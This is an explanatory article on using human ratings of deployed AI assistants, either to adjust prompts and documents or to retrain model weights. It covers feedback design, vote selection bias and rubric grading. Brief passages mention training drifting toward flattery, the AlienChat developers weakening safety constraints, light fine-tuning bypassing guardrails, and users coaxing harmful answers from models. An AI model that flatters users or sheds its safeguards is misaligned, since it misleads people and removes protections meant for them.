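# Human feedback on deployed AI applications: adjusting the application or training the model

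## The two uses of a human rating

Users of chatbots, coding assistants and other AI products can often rate the output with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, a star score or a comment box. Some companies also pay experts to grade answers. These ratings have two uses. A company can use them to measure how well its product works, then change the product's instructions, documents and tools without changing the underlying AI model. The company or the model's developer can also turn the ratings into training data and change the model itself. The same rating can serve both purposes, and the person who gave it usually cannot tell how it will be used.

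### What an AI application contains

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs that the trainers want become more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so a user who tells a chatbot that it is wrong usually changes only the model's input text.

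The prompt is the text that goes into the model. The user writes part of it, and the company that built the product writes another part, the system prompt, which might describe the assistant's job and forbid it to promise refunds. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from a help article that was never in its training data. Tools are functions that ordinary code runs when the model calls them, such as looking up an order or opening a support ticket. The application is all of this together, with any filters and screens around it.

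Lawyers need to distinguish the model from the application as much as engineers do. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. To find a clearer boundary, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 regulatory and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define the model narrowly, as its trained parameters (the weights) plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them, and treat prompts, document stores and interfaces as part of the system around it.

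### Prompts Π and weights Θ

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on improving prompts automatically, give a notation that fits both uses of a rating. Their system Φ makes one or more calls to a language model. Each call has its own prompt and runs on some set of weights; Π is the collection of all the prompts and Θ the collection of all the weights. A task consists of an input x and some grading information m, such as the right answer or a marking scheme. A metric μ compares the system's output with m and returns a score between 0 and 1. The aim is to find

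(Π*, Θ*) = arg max over (Π, Θ) of E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ],

that is, the prompts and weights that give the highest average score over the tasks the system will meet. Nothing in the formula favours one route. A gain of two points from a better prompt is worth exactly as much as a gain of two points from better weights. GEPA's own method holds Θ still and searches over Π.

In the paper, Π covers instructions and worked examples. Here, it covers everything a builder can edit without changing the weights (Θ), including documents and tools. Steering means changing Π in this wider sense. Training means changing Θ, and is called fine-tuning when it starts from a finished model.

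Human ratings enter through μ. A customer's question rarely comes with a right answer, so a person's judgment has to stand in for m, and that judgment can be wrong or missing. A grader's comments help as well as the score, because a score of 0 shows only that something failed. Agrawal and colleagues point out that human graders can often explain their marks, and that these explanations can guide edits to the prompt.

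### A support assistant

An imaginary software company sells an invoicing program and runs a support assistant on a rented model. It pays to send text to the model provider's computers and never holds the weights. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, and an assumed 10% of them, or 5,000, leave the user dissatisfied. If a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0, the average μ is 0.90, and raising it to 0.92 would leave 1,000 fewer users dissatisfied each month. The company cannot observe μ directly because it sees only what people click, type and do.

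Suppose a user asks a company's AI assistant how to export last year's invoices. The assistant replies with seven steps through a menu that the company removed in the spring. The user clicks thumbs-down and types, "That menu is gone, and I didn't need an essay."

When the company uses a rating to edit the prompt, it first logs the rating with the conversation, the system prompt version, the help articles the search returned and the model name. A dashboard counts ratings by week and topic. Up to this point, the company is doing post-deployment monitoring, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation.

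Suppose the dashboard shows that thumbs-downs on export questions have doubled since the spring. Someone on the support team reads thirty of the conversations and finds that the search keeps returning an article about the old menu. The team replaces the article, adds a line to the system prompt asking for the fewest steps needed, tests the new version and releases it. None of this changes the model's parameters Θ. The company could delete the ratings the next day and the fix would still work, because a person has already understood the complaint and acted on it.

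A human rating can be used to train the model, but a thumbs-down alone provides little to train on because it marks one answer as bad without showing what a good one would look like. So someone writes or picks a better answer, and the two answers form a preference pair. The tuning service described in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* takes prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and trains the model to make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Google Cloud recommends first doing ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

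Sometimes users supply the better answer themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses logs from writing and coding assistants, where people correct a draft before they use it. Its simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the corrected text. A developer with many ratings can instead train a reward model to predict them and use its scores to train the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whichever method the company picks, the export complaint becomes one record among many. Training adjusts the weights slightly for each batch of records and produces a new checkpoint for the company to test and deploy.

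Nobody directly controls how training on a pair like this one changes the model. The better answer named the right menu but was also shorter, so training may make short answers more likely everywhere, including for questions that need seven steps. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe that one message can support several changes in behaviour that ought to generalise to different extents, so they split each message into parts of three types before training on it. A "Fix" is a requirement the answer must meet to be valid at all, here the correct menu. A "Spec" is a refinement that applies under certain conditions, and the remark about the essay is probably one. A "Null" part gives no reliable direction for improvement, as "useless!" would if the user had added it. Sorting feedback this way would also help whoever edits the prompt.

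Training would also be an odd way to correct the menu instructions. Until someone replaces the article, the search will keep adding the old instructions to the prompt, and the retrained model would have to contradict them to answer correctly.

A change to the application is also easier to undo than a change to the model. An editor can delete a line from a prompt. If a user asks the company to erase a conversation, the company can delete it from a log, but the conversation's effect on trained weights isn't stored in a separate place where it could be deleted. Sun and colleagues raise this problem in discussing Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, which restricted the service after the disputed personal data had already shaped the model's weights.

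### Who can make each change, and whom it reaches

| | Steering (Π) | Training (Θ) | Who meets the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | In its own products | Yes | Potentially every application and user of the model |
| Firm renting a model | In its own application | Only if the provider sells tuning | Users of that firm's tuned copy |
| Firm running open weights (weights published for download) | In its own application | Yes, given hardware and staff | Users of that firm's copy |

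A developer's change to a shared model therefore has by far the widest reach. ChatGPT's users saw this in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model. But the developer may know little about how its model is used. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers lack this knowledge unless a deploying firm monitors the use, or hears about it from customers, and shares what it learns. The invoicing company's model provider won't know about the 5,000 unhappy users until the company tells it. The company's own repair changes only its own application, so it doesn't help another firm with a similar fault.

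For the renting firm, the middle row of the table depends on which fine-tuning services are for sale, and the choice in late 2026 is patchy. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in steps. It stopped accepting new jobs on May 7, 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that it was offering reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5, with restricted access, but OpenAI will remove that model from its own service on December 11. Google's announcement, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, covers 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite.

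Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many developers. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own models, several versions of Meta's Llama and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic had retired from its own service in April.

The models a customer may train tend to be older or smaller than the best ones it may rent. One reason Agrawal and colleagues give for working on prompts is that many applications "simply cannot finetune the weights of the largest or best-performing LLMs". If the invoicing company wants the strongest model, it should probably assume that it can change only Π. It could switch to a weaker model that it can train, but training would have to make up the difference in quality before the company gained anything.

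Training an open-weight model raises no question of permission, but it takes more work. Brown (2026), in *Mastering Model Adaptation*, contrasts a managed service, where the customer supplies data and a few settings, with running an open model on one's own cluster, where the customer handles the processors and the training code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) describes a halfway arrangement for two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, in which the customer writes the scoring rule and the training runs on Amazon's machines.

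### Doubtful cases

Sun and colleagues ask whether each part of a system is a component and whether it consists of trained parameters. The answers are enough to classify most cases. A system prompt, a document store and a setting for how randomly the software picks the next word are all outside the model.

Using human ratings to produce an adapter counts as training the model, however small the adapter is. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as Brown explains it, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts a much smaller set of added layers. Although the original file does not change, Sun and colleagues count the added weights as part of the model because they come from training, help compute every answer, and are of no use alone.

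A memory of past corrections is harder to classify intuitively, but it is a form of steering. Suppose the assistant stores the note "the old export menu no longer exists" and adds it to later prompts whenever somebody asks about exports. The assistant has learned from feedback in the everyday sense, but the note is text that acts through the prompt, and deleting it restores the old behaviour exactly. Sun and colleagues class memory stores as system components. Automated prompt search of GEPA's kind is also steering, even though it uses training examples and scores.

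The most contestable case is a reward model that only picks among outputs. The rented model writes four answers, a second model trained on human ratings scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The ratings train the scorer but leave the rented model unchanged. The nearest case that Sun and colleagues discuss is the trained output filter, and they don't quite settle how to classify it. They count it as part of a model "in some cases" and later list output filters among system-level components. Read strictly, Agrawal and colleagues' Θ would include the scorer's weights if the scorer were a language model. It is more useful to let Θ mean the weights of the model that writes the answers, which makes picking among outputs a form of steering.

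Training can raise the chance that each attempt is good, while picking the best of several attempts can only select from what the model already writes. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being good, four attempts contain at least one good answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and a perfect scorer would find it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the probability of a good answer among four attempts is only about 0.4%.

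Steering is not necessarily milder than training, though. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another firm's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the model could already write such text, but the court looked instead at what they had done around the model, including changing the system prompt and weakening safety constraints.

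European law also draws a distinction that an engineer would not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original training. The guidelines that set this threshold are not legally binding. Building an adapter for the invoicing company would fall far below the threshold but would still be training. Sun and colleagues doubt that computation is a good measure, because light fine-tuning can be enough to bypass a model's safety guardrails.

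### When the provider replaces the model

For a firm that rents a model, "fixed" means only that the firm itself does not change the weights. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic notified customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and retired the model on November 30. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but it may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models.

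For the support assistant, this means Θ can change even in a month when the company edits nothing. The 10% may then rise or fall. A prompt full of small corrections for the old model's habits may work badly with the new one, and a dashboard that does not record which model wrote each answer will mix the two models' answers. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on described keeping up with rapid vendor releases as a barrier to monitoring.

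Fine-tuning a rented model doesn't protect a customer from the model's retirement. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with the base model, and its *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The customer keeps its preference pairs and can train again if someone still sells the training. A firm that has downloaded open weights can keep running them for as long as it likes.

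Providers can remove even the controls that sit outside the model's weights. Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's programming interface removed the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Anthropic advises customers to guide the model's behaviour through the prompt instead.

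## Collecting feedback from users and experts

The invoicing company has five ways to learn what people think of its assistant's answers. Users can vote on an answer, write a comment, or choose between two answers side by side. The company can also infer a judgment from what users do next, or pay experts to grade a sample. All of these are explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, except users' behaviour, which is implicit feedback that somebody has to interpret.

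| Kind | Volume | Cost | Detail | Main bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A few per hundred conversations | Almost none | Good or bad, with no reason | Unhappy users vote more often | Watching for changes; training, if there are very many |
| Written comments | Usually fewer than votes | Time to read them | High | People report faults even when they are broadly content | Steering |
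| Side-by-side choices | As many as users will put up with | A second answer each time | Which answer won, rarely why | Position, length and appearance | Training |
| Behaviour | Some trace in nearly every conversation | Storage and interpretation | Little from a click, a lot from a correction | One action can have several meanings | Steering; training, after filtering |
| Expert grades | Hundreds | Several dollars each | High | Experts don't know whether the user's problem went away | Measurement |

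### What users think they are rating

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no feedback mechanism. The other 32 mostly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often followed by a list of reasons and a text box. Almost all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback or for as much detail about it.

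The researchers then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Even for a simple feature that generated one item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. All participants noticed thumbs below the answer, but some missed thumbs laid over an image. A five-star rating did worse than thumbs, and one participant complained of "too many shades of gray".

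Votes are also a poor way to find out about harm. Some participants who had to report a potentially harmful answer thought the thumbs were only for voting, so they searched the menus for a way to report it. The lists of reasons in the 32 products always covered topics such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered bias or offensive content. A lack of complaints about harm in a company's votes is therefore weak evidence that its product causes none.

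Most participants liked having both a list of reasons and a text box. The company can use the list to sort complaints, but someone editing a prompt or a help article needs the explanations people write in the box. Some people thought the box was only for problems missing from the list because it was labeled "Do you have any other feedback?"

Comments are much less useful as a measure of satisfaction. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments with satisfaction ratings in two software surveys and found that positive comments were a good sign of satisfaction, but negative comments were not a good sign of dissatisfaction. Many users who rated the product highly used the comment box to ask for a fix.

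When a user downvotes without giving a reason, the company has to guess it. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, studied a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. They used an LLM judge to assign a likely reason to each of 283 downvotes and checked a sample by hand. About 39% of the downvoted comments raised a problem that did not exist, 17% were trivial and 15% asked for unreasonable detail. But another 22% were correct points that the paper's author had dismissed, although some of those were minor. Training against every downvoted comment would also teach the model to stop making correct points like these, and users' taste for flattery adds to that risk.

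### Choosing between two answers, and paying experts

A side-by-side choice gives a developer a preference pair without further work, so it suits training best. However, it requires a second answer each time and interrupts the user. The layout may also affect the choice. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Software should therefore put the two answers in random order and record their positions.

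People's reasons for comparing answers also affect the feedback they give. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. Many visitors come to test the models, and their conversations contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than everyday use does. A company that trained its model on these choices would fit it to testers' interests.

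Expert grading is slow. If a support specialist needs six minutes per conversation, grading 300 takes 30 hours. But the company decides which conversations the experts see, and it can draw them at random, so satisfied users who never click anything are as likely to be included as angry ones. This makes expert grades the best of the five for measurement. An LLM judge can extend the grading to many more conversations, provided the company corrects for the judge's errors.

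Experts cannot always judge an answer either. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), two annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, checked revised answers and marked 16 of 110 samples as outside their knowledge. Comparing two long answers was so hard that the researchers left human comparison out of the study. An expert on the invoicing program would be better at judging answers to export questions, but still would not know whether the customer got the file.

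### How many users respond

Chang and colleagues (2026) report that 1–3% of users give thumbs feedback. They took this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells analytics for AI products. The figure is plausible, but it is older and less well supported than its appearance in their paper suggests.

Companies' and researchers' own logs provide better evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample voted on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). On the paper-reviewing website, Nguyen and colleagues counted 690 votes on 27,587 comments (2.5%). Response rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether they count users, conversations or single answers.

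### Why 64% of votes can mean 90% satisfaction

A low response rate can bias feedback because users who vote usually differ from those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs ratings from Anthropic's Claude, cautions that voters are a self-selected group whose ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

Suppose that 45,000 of the support assistant's 50,000 monthly conversations satisfy the user and 5,000 do not. If 1% of satisfied users vote, all of them up, and 5% of dissatisfied users vote, all of them down, the company receives 450 up-votes and 250 down-votes. Its dashboard shows 64% positive votes, even though 90% of users are satisfied.

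Now suppose a designer makes the thumbs-up button more inviting, and satisfied users vote twice as often. Up-votes rise to 900 while down-votes stay at 250, so the dashboard shows 78% up-votes even though the assistant's answers have not changed.

The general relation is easiest to write in odds. Let q be the share of satisfied users, r₊ and r₋ the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, and p the share of votes that are positive. Then

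p / (1 − p) = [ q / (1 − q) ] × ( r₊ / r₋ ).

In the example, the true odds are 9 to 1. The voting rates multiply them by 1/5, giving 1.8 to 1, or 64%. With the new button, the factor is 2/5 and the odds are 3.6 to 1.

If the ratio of the voting rates stays constant, p still moves in the right direction when quality changes. A fall in satisfaction from 90% to 88% would lower the original dashboard figure from 64% to 59%. Votes can therefore be used to detect a drop in quality, as long as the design of the button doesn't change. Comparisons between different ways of asking for feedback are unreliable. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that a permanent button attracts people with strong opinions, while an active request reaches some other users but annoys some people, so each method has its own bias.

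The company can't work out q from the votes alone. The same 450 up-votes and 250 down-votes would arise if only 60% of users were satisfied, and votes came from 1.5% of the 30,000 satisfied users and 1.25% of the 20,000 dissatisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the difficulty as two known quantities and three unknowns. The company knows how many people voted and how many voted up, but it doesn't know q, r₊ or r₋.

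Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested several corrections for uneven voting on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had already scored every answer. They hid the scores and simulated voters, making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the estimate from the simulated votes was 26%. Reweighting the votes so that each topic counted in proportion to its real traffic raised the estimate only to 36–38%, because dissatisfied users still voted more within every topic.

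One method came close, with an estimate of 55% and a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It started from the assumptions that roughly 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to vote. These assumptions can also make the estimate less accurate than the raw votes. When the simulation had no link between satisfaction and voting, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the raw votes were off by 2.5.

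They also cite a real deployment in which votes suggested 34% quality and a correction gave 83%. The 83% deserves some caution because it comes from their own earlier filing, whose core method missed the true value in all 50 repeated simulations.

The invoicing company's estimate of user satisfaction depends on the ratio r₋/r₊. With 64% positive votes, a ratio of 2.5 implies that 82% of users are satisfied, a ratio of 5 implies 90%, and a ratio of 8 implies 94%. To learn the ratio, the company needs some conversations whose quality it knows whether or not the user voted. It could have experts grade a random sample, or ask randomly chosen users whether the answer solved their problem, although some of those users won't reply.

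### Reading behaviour

Users' behaviour provides far more data than their votes, but it is harder to interpret. On the paper-reviewing website, users could click "resolve" to mark a comment as addressed. They resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people also used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with, so treating every click as a sign of success would be wrong in many cases.

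The user's next message is often a clearer signal. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of developers' replies to the Google assistant. The model detected sentiment in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as received a vote, and about seven in eight of these turns were negative. Its labels matched human labels in 75% of a checked sample. An early version misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from the error text. Sentiment reflects the user's opinion of the answer, which can be positive even when the code contains a subtle bug.

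Long tasks with AI agents seem to produce even more corrections. *PersonaForge* (2026), using a list of correction phrases, found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. But *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) argues from simulated service tasks that a reply helps only if the user has seen the result of the agent's actions. If a user writes "I clicked Export and nothing happened", the invoicing company learns that the user tried the step and it failed. If the user moves on to a question about tax codes instead, they may have succeeded or given up, and the company can't tell which.

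Chang and colleagues recorded how people read. They paid crowd workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice, while a website logged each worker's mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking. The final dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 tasks. In 695 of these tasks, the worker compared two answers, and the researchers tried to predict which one the worker preferred.

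A model given only the text predicted which of two answers a person preferred about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, and adding mouse data alone raised it to 63%. People tended to read further into the answer they liked, and reading further into a long answer meant scrolling with the mouse.

The team then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. On a ten-point scale scored by an LLM judge, training on text-based predictions raised quality by 0.12 points and training on mouse-based predictions raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which could weight the predictions by confidence but had no confidence scores for the stated choices. The result is promising for mouse data, but it comes from paid workers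 who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. A customer looking for an invoice may behave differently. Chang and colleagues also warn that their work could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without people's consent.

### The dispute over feedback found in conversations

Researchers disagree about whether the complaints and corrections in ordinary chats are good enough to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) call them "noisy as a learning signal", while Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the usual tests fail to show their value.

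Both teams sort feedback into the same five types: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying that it is wrong and explaining how to fix it, asking for missing information, and praising the answer. Liu and colleagues labelled about a hundred conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. When they used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. A current model would probably do better.

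Liu and colleagues found praise risky to train on because some of it came from users who had gotten a model to answer a harmful request and wanted it to continue. They therefore focused on complaints. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacement answers, one from the original question alone and one from the question, the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each kind of replacement.

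On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the answers informed by complaints did better in three of four comparisons and equally well in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it did worse in all four. With complaints from one of the two chat collections, for instance, Vicuna scored 6.86 instead of 6.38 on MT-Bench, but 23.4 instead of 28.0 on WildBench, below the 26.0 it scored before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

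Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a narrower question: whether a user's feedback helps a model revise a faulty answer when its weights stay the same. The model wrote two revisions of each answer, one with the feedback and one without, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem. They used 1,000 real complaints and 2,000 answers in which they had planted an error, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code.

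| Revising model | Faulty answers | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Real complaints | 26% | 53% |

In a further test on planted errors, the models did better even when told only that something was wrong, which is about as much information as a thumbs-down gives. The large model's rate rose from 86% to 90% and the small one's from 49% to 60% on a subset of the questions.

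The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. They asked the LLM judge which revision was better, this time without showing it the feedback. For real complaints, the judge chose the fixed answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. It tended to favor improvements in style. If LLM judges often miss real repairs, experiments that rely on them will undervalue feedback.

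The main weakness is the measure of whether a problem was resolved. It agreed well with human annotators on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but kappa was only 0.24 on real complaints. The rise from 70% to 89% and the finding that the judge picked the fixed answer in 34% of cases therefore both rest on a measure that people barely agreed with. The measure also favours revisions written in response to the complaint, since it checks whether the answer makes the requested change. The results on planted errors are firmer evidence, and there the judge still failed to choose the large model's corrected answer in 45% of cases.

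Liu and colleagues' own results partly support this criticism. A reward model given only the original question preferred the answer informed by the complaint in 19% of cases. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. Even then, the informed answer did no better than the one written from scratch, so the reward model's lack of information doesn't fully explain the result.

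In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues started from real conversations in which GPT-4 had detected dissatisfaction. These made up about 12% of the total, while 5% showed satisfaction. They paired each answer that had annoyed the user with a new answer from the model being trained, and treated the new answer as the better one. On WildBench, where Liu and colleagues had found no benefit, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.4. Hiding the user's complaint from the model while it wrote the new answers made little difference, so most of the gain apparently came from knowing which answers had failed.

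The papers on the two sides tested different uses of complaints, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. A complaint is good evidence about the answer it refers to, so a support team can use it to find and repair a fault, and it can also mark a bad answer for training. There is much weaker evidence that a model improves on other questions by imitating answers rewritten to satisfy complaints.

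Many complaints express only one person's wishes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person may want bacon. Before their experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86% of them. The invoicing company can save a personal wish in a note for that customer, whereas training the shared model on it would apply it to every customer.

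### What to store with each rating

A vote is nearly worthless if the company cannot reconstruct what the user saw. The log should be complete from the first day, because nobody can recover last month's search results after the help articles have changed. For each rating the company should keep:

- the four things logged with the export complaint (conversation, prompt version, model name and retrieved articles), with the articles saved as they read at the time;
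- any adapter and model settings;
- each tool call with its inputs and result;
- the design and wording of the feedback form, whether the user was on web or mobile, and how many people saw the form without responding;
- for a side-by-side choice, both answers and their positions;
- for an expert's grade, who gave it and under which instructions;
- what the user agreed to, including whether the company may use the conversation for training, and when it must delete the record.

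The form's design belongs on the list because the button raised the dashboard figure from 64% to 78%. The platform also belongs there because Frik and colleagues found products that invited both praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on mobile.

A feedback record needs a separate field for consent because rating a response can also share the conversation. The thumbs data in *Who's in Charge?* include every earlier turn of the conversation, and Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary chats. Frik and colleagues found that some products gave no privacy notice in their mobile versions. A customer who clicks thumbs-down to complain about a missing menu may not expect the company to keep the invoice details from three messages earlier, let alone train on them. If the company stores the permission with the rating, it can still use the complaint to fix the help article and leave the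 conversation out of the training data.

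## Measuring a deployed application with human ratings

The invoicing company measures how often its assistant gives acceptable answers by having people grade a random sample of conversations against written criteria. It reports the share that passed, with a margin of error.

### From a random sample to an interval

A program picks 400 of the month's 50,000 conversations. Every conversation must have the same chance of selection, including those where the user gave up after one message. Picking random answers would give long conversations more weight, because they contain more answers. The sample will include few examples of any rare topic. If 3% of conversations concern exports, the sample will contain about 12 of them, so a company worried about exports should grade an extra batch of those conversations and report the results separately.

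The graders need a rubric, a written account of what makes an answer acceptable. The support assistant's rubric might require that the steps match the current version of the program and answer the user's question. Adding checks makes a rubric stricter, sometimes by accident. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an LLM judge graded answers that human annotators had already found faithful to their source documents. It passed 81% of them when it gave a single verdict, but only 41% when each answer had to pass ten generic checks. If a good answer has a 91.5% chance of passing each check independently, its chance of passing all ten is 0.915¹⁰, or 41%. Model-generated checks also tended to require content that the task did not. The company should include checks only for faults that it would want to fix.

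Two support specialists then grade all 400 conversations separately, without seeing each other's grades or the user's vote. At six minutes per conversation, this takes each of them 40 hours. Suppose they produce these grades:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 344 | 16 |
| A: unacceptable | 16 | 24 |

They agree on 368 conversations, or 92%. But each of them passes 90% of conversations, and two people who did that at random would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

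κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

Kappa depends on how common bad answers are. If half of the conversations were bad and the specialists still disagreed on 8%, kappa would be 0.84. The company should therefore report the four counts alongside kappa. Here the counts show a real problem, because B failed only 24 of the 40 conversations that A failed.

A third person can settle the 32 disputes, or the two specialists can discuss them. The company should choose the method before anyone sees the grades and keep the original grades. With a third person, the final score could range from 86% if they passed none of the disputed conversations to 94% if they passed all of them. Suppose they pass half. Then 360 of the 400 conversations are acceptable, or 90%.

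The usual 95% interval for a share θ̂ estimated from n random conversations is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √( θ̂(1 − θ̂) / n ) = 0.90 ± 1.96 × √( 0.09 / 400 ) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.03.

The company can report 90%, with an interval from 87% to 93%. The total number of conversations hardly matters, so 400 grades would give almost the same interval for a product with five million conversations a month. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many grades. When the company compares two months, both samples contribute error, so the margin on the difference is about ±4 points, and the company would usually be unable to confirm an improvement from 90% to 92%.

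The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If both specialists wrongly believe that the old export menu still exists, they will agree with each other and pass answers that don't work.

The company can also use the sample to estimate how much more likely dissatisfied users are to vote than satisfied ones, which it can't work out from the votes alone. If the specialists accept roughly the same answers that satisfy users, the interval implies that dissatisfied users are between 3.7 and 7.4 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones.

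### Why graders change their criteria

Graders rarely know all their criteria before they start. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who used language models in their work. The participants tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks while the user grades sample outputs. Most worked on a prompt for picking out named entities in 100 tweets.

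Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading kept changing their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of faults, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Several participants wanted to change earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent.

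A study of nine people in short sessions can't show how large the effect is, but later tools build on the finding. They include *RubricCraft* (2026) and the system described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which derives scoring criteria from outputs instead of asking for them at the start. Changed criteria aren't always better, though, because someone who relaxes a rule may have learned what users need or may have gotten used to what the model produces.

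Having a language model revise a rubric does not necessarily improve it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics without any human grades and found that LLM judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a rubric based on human grades failed any report that omitted a real risk. A model asked to review the rubric deleted that check as "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

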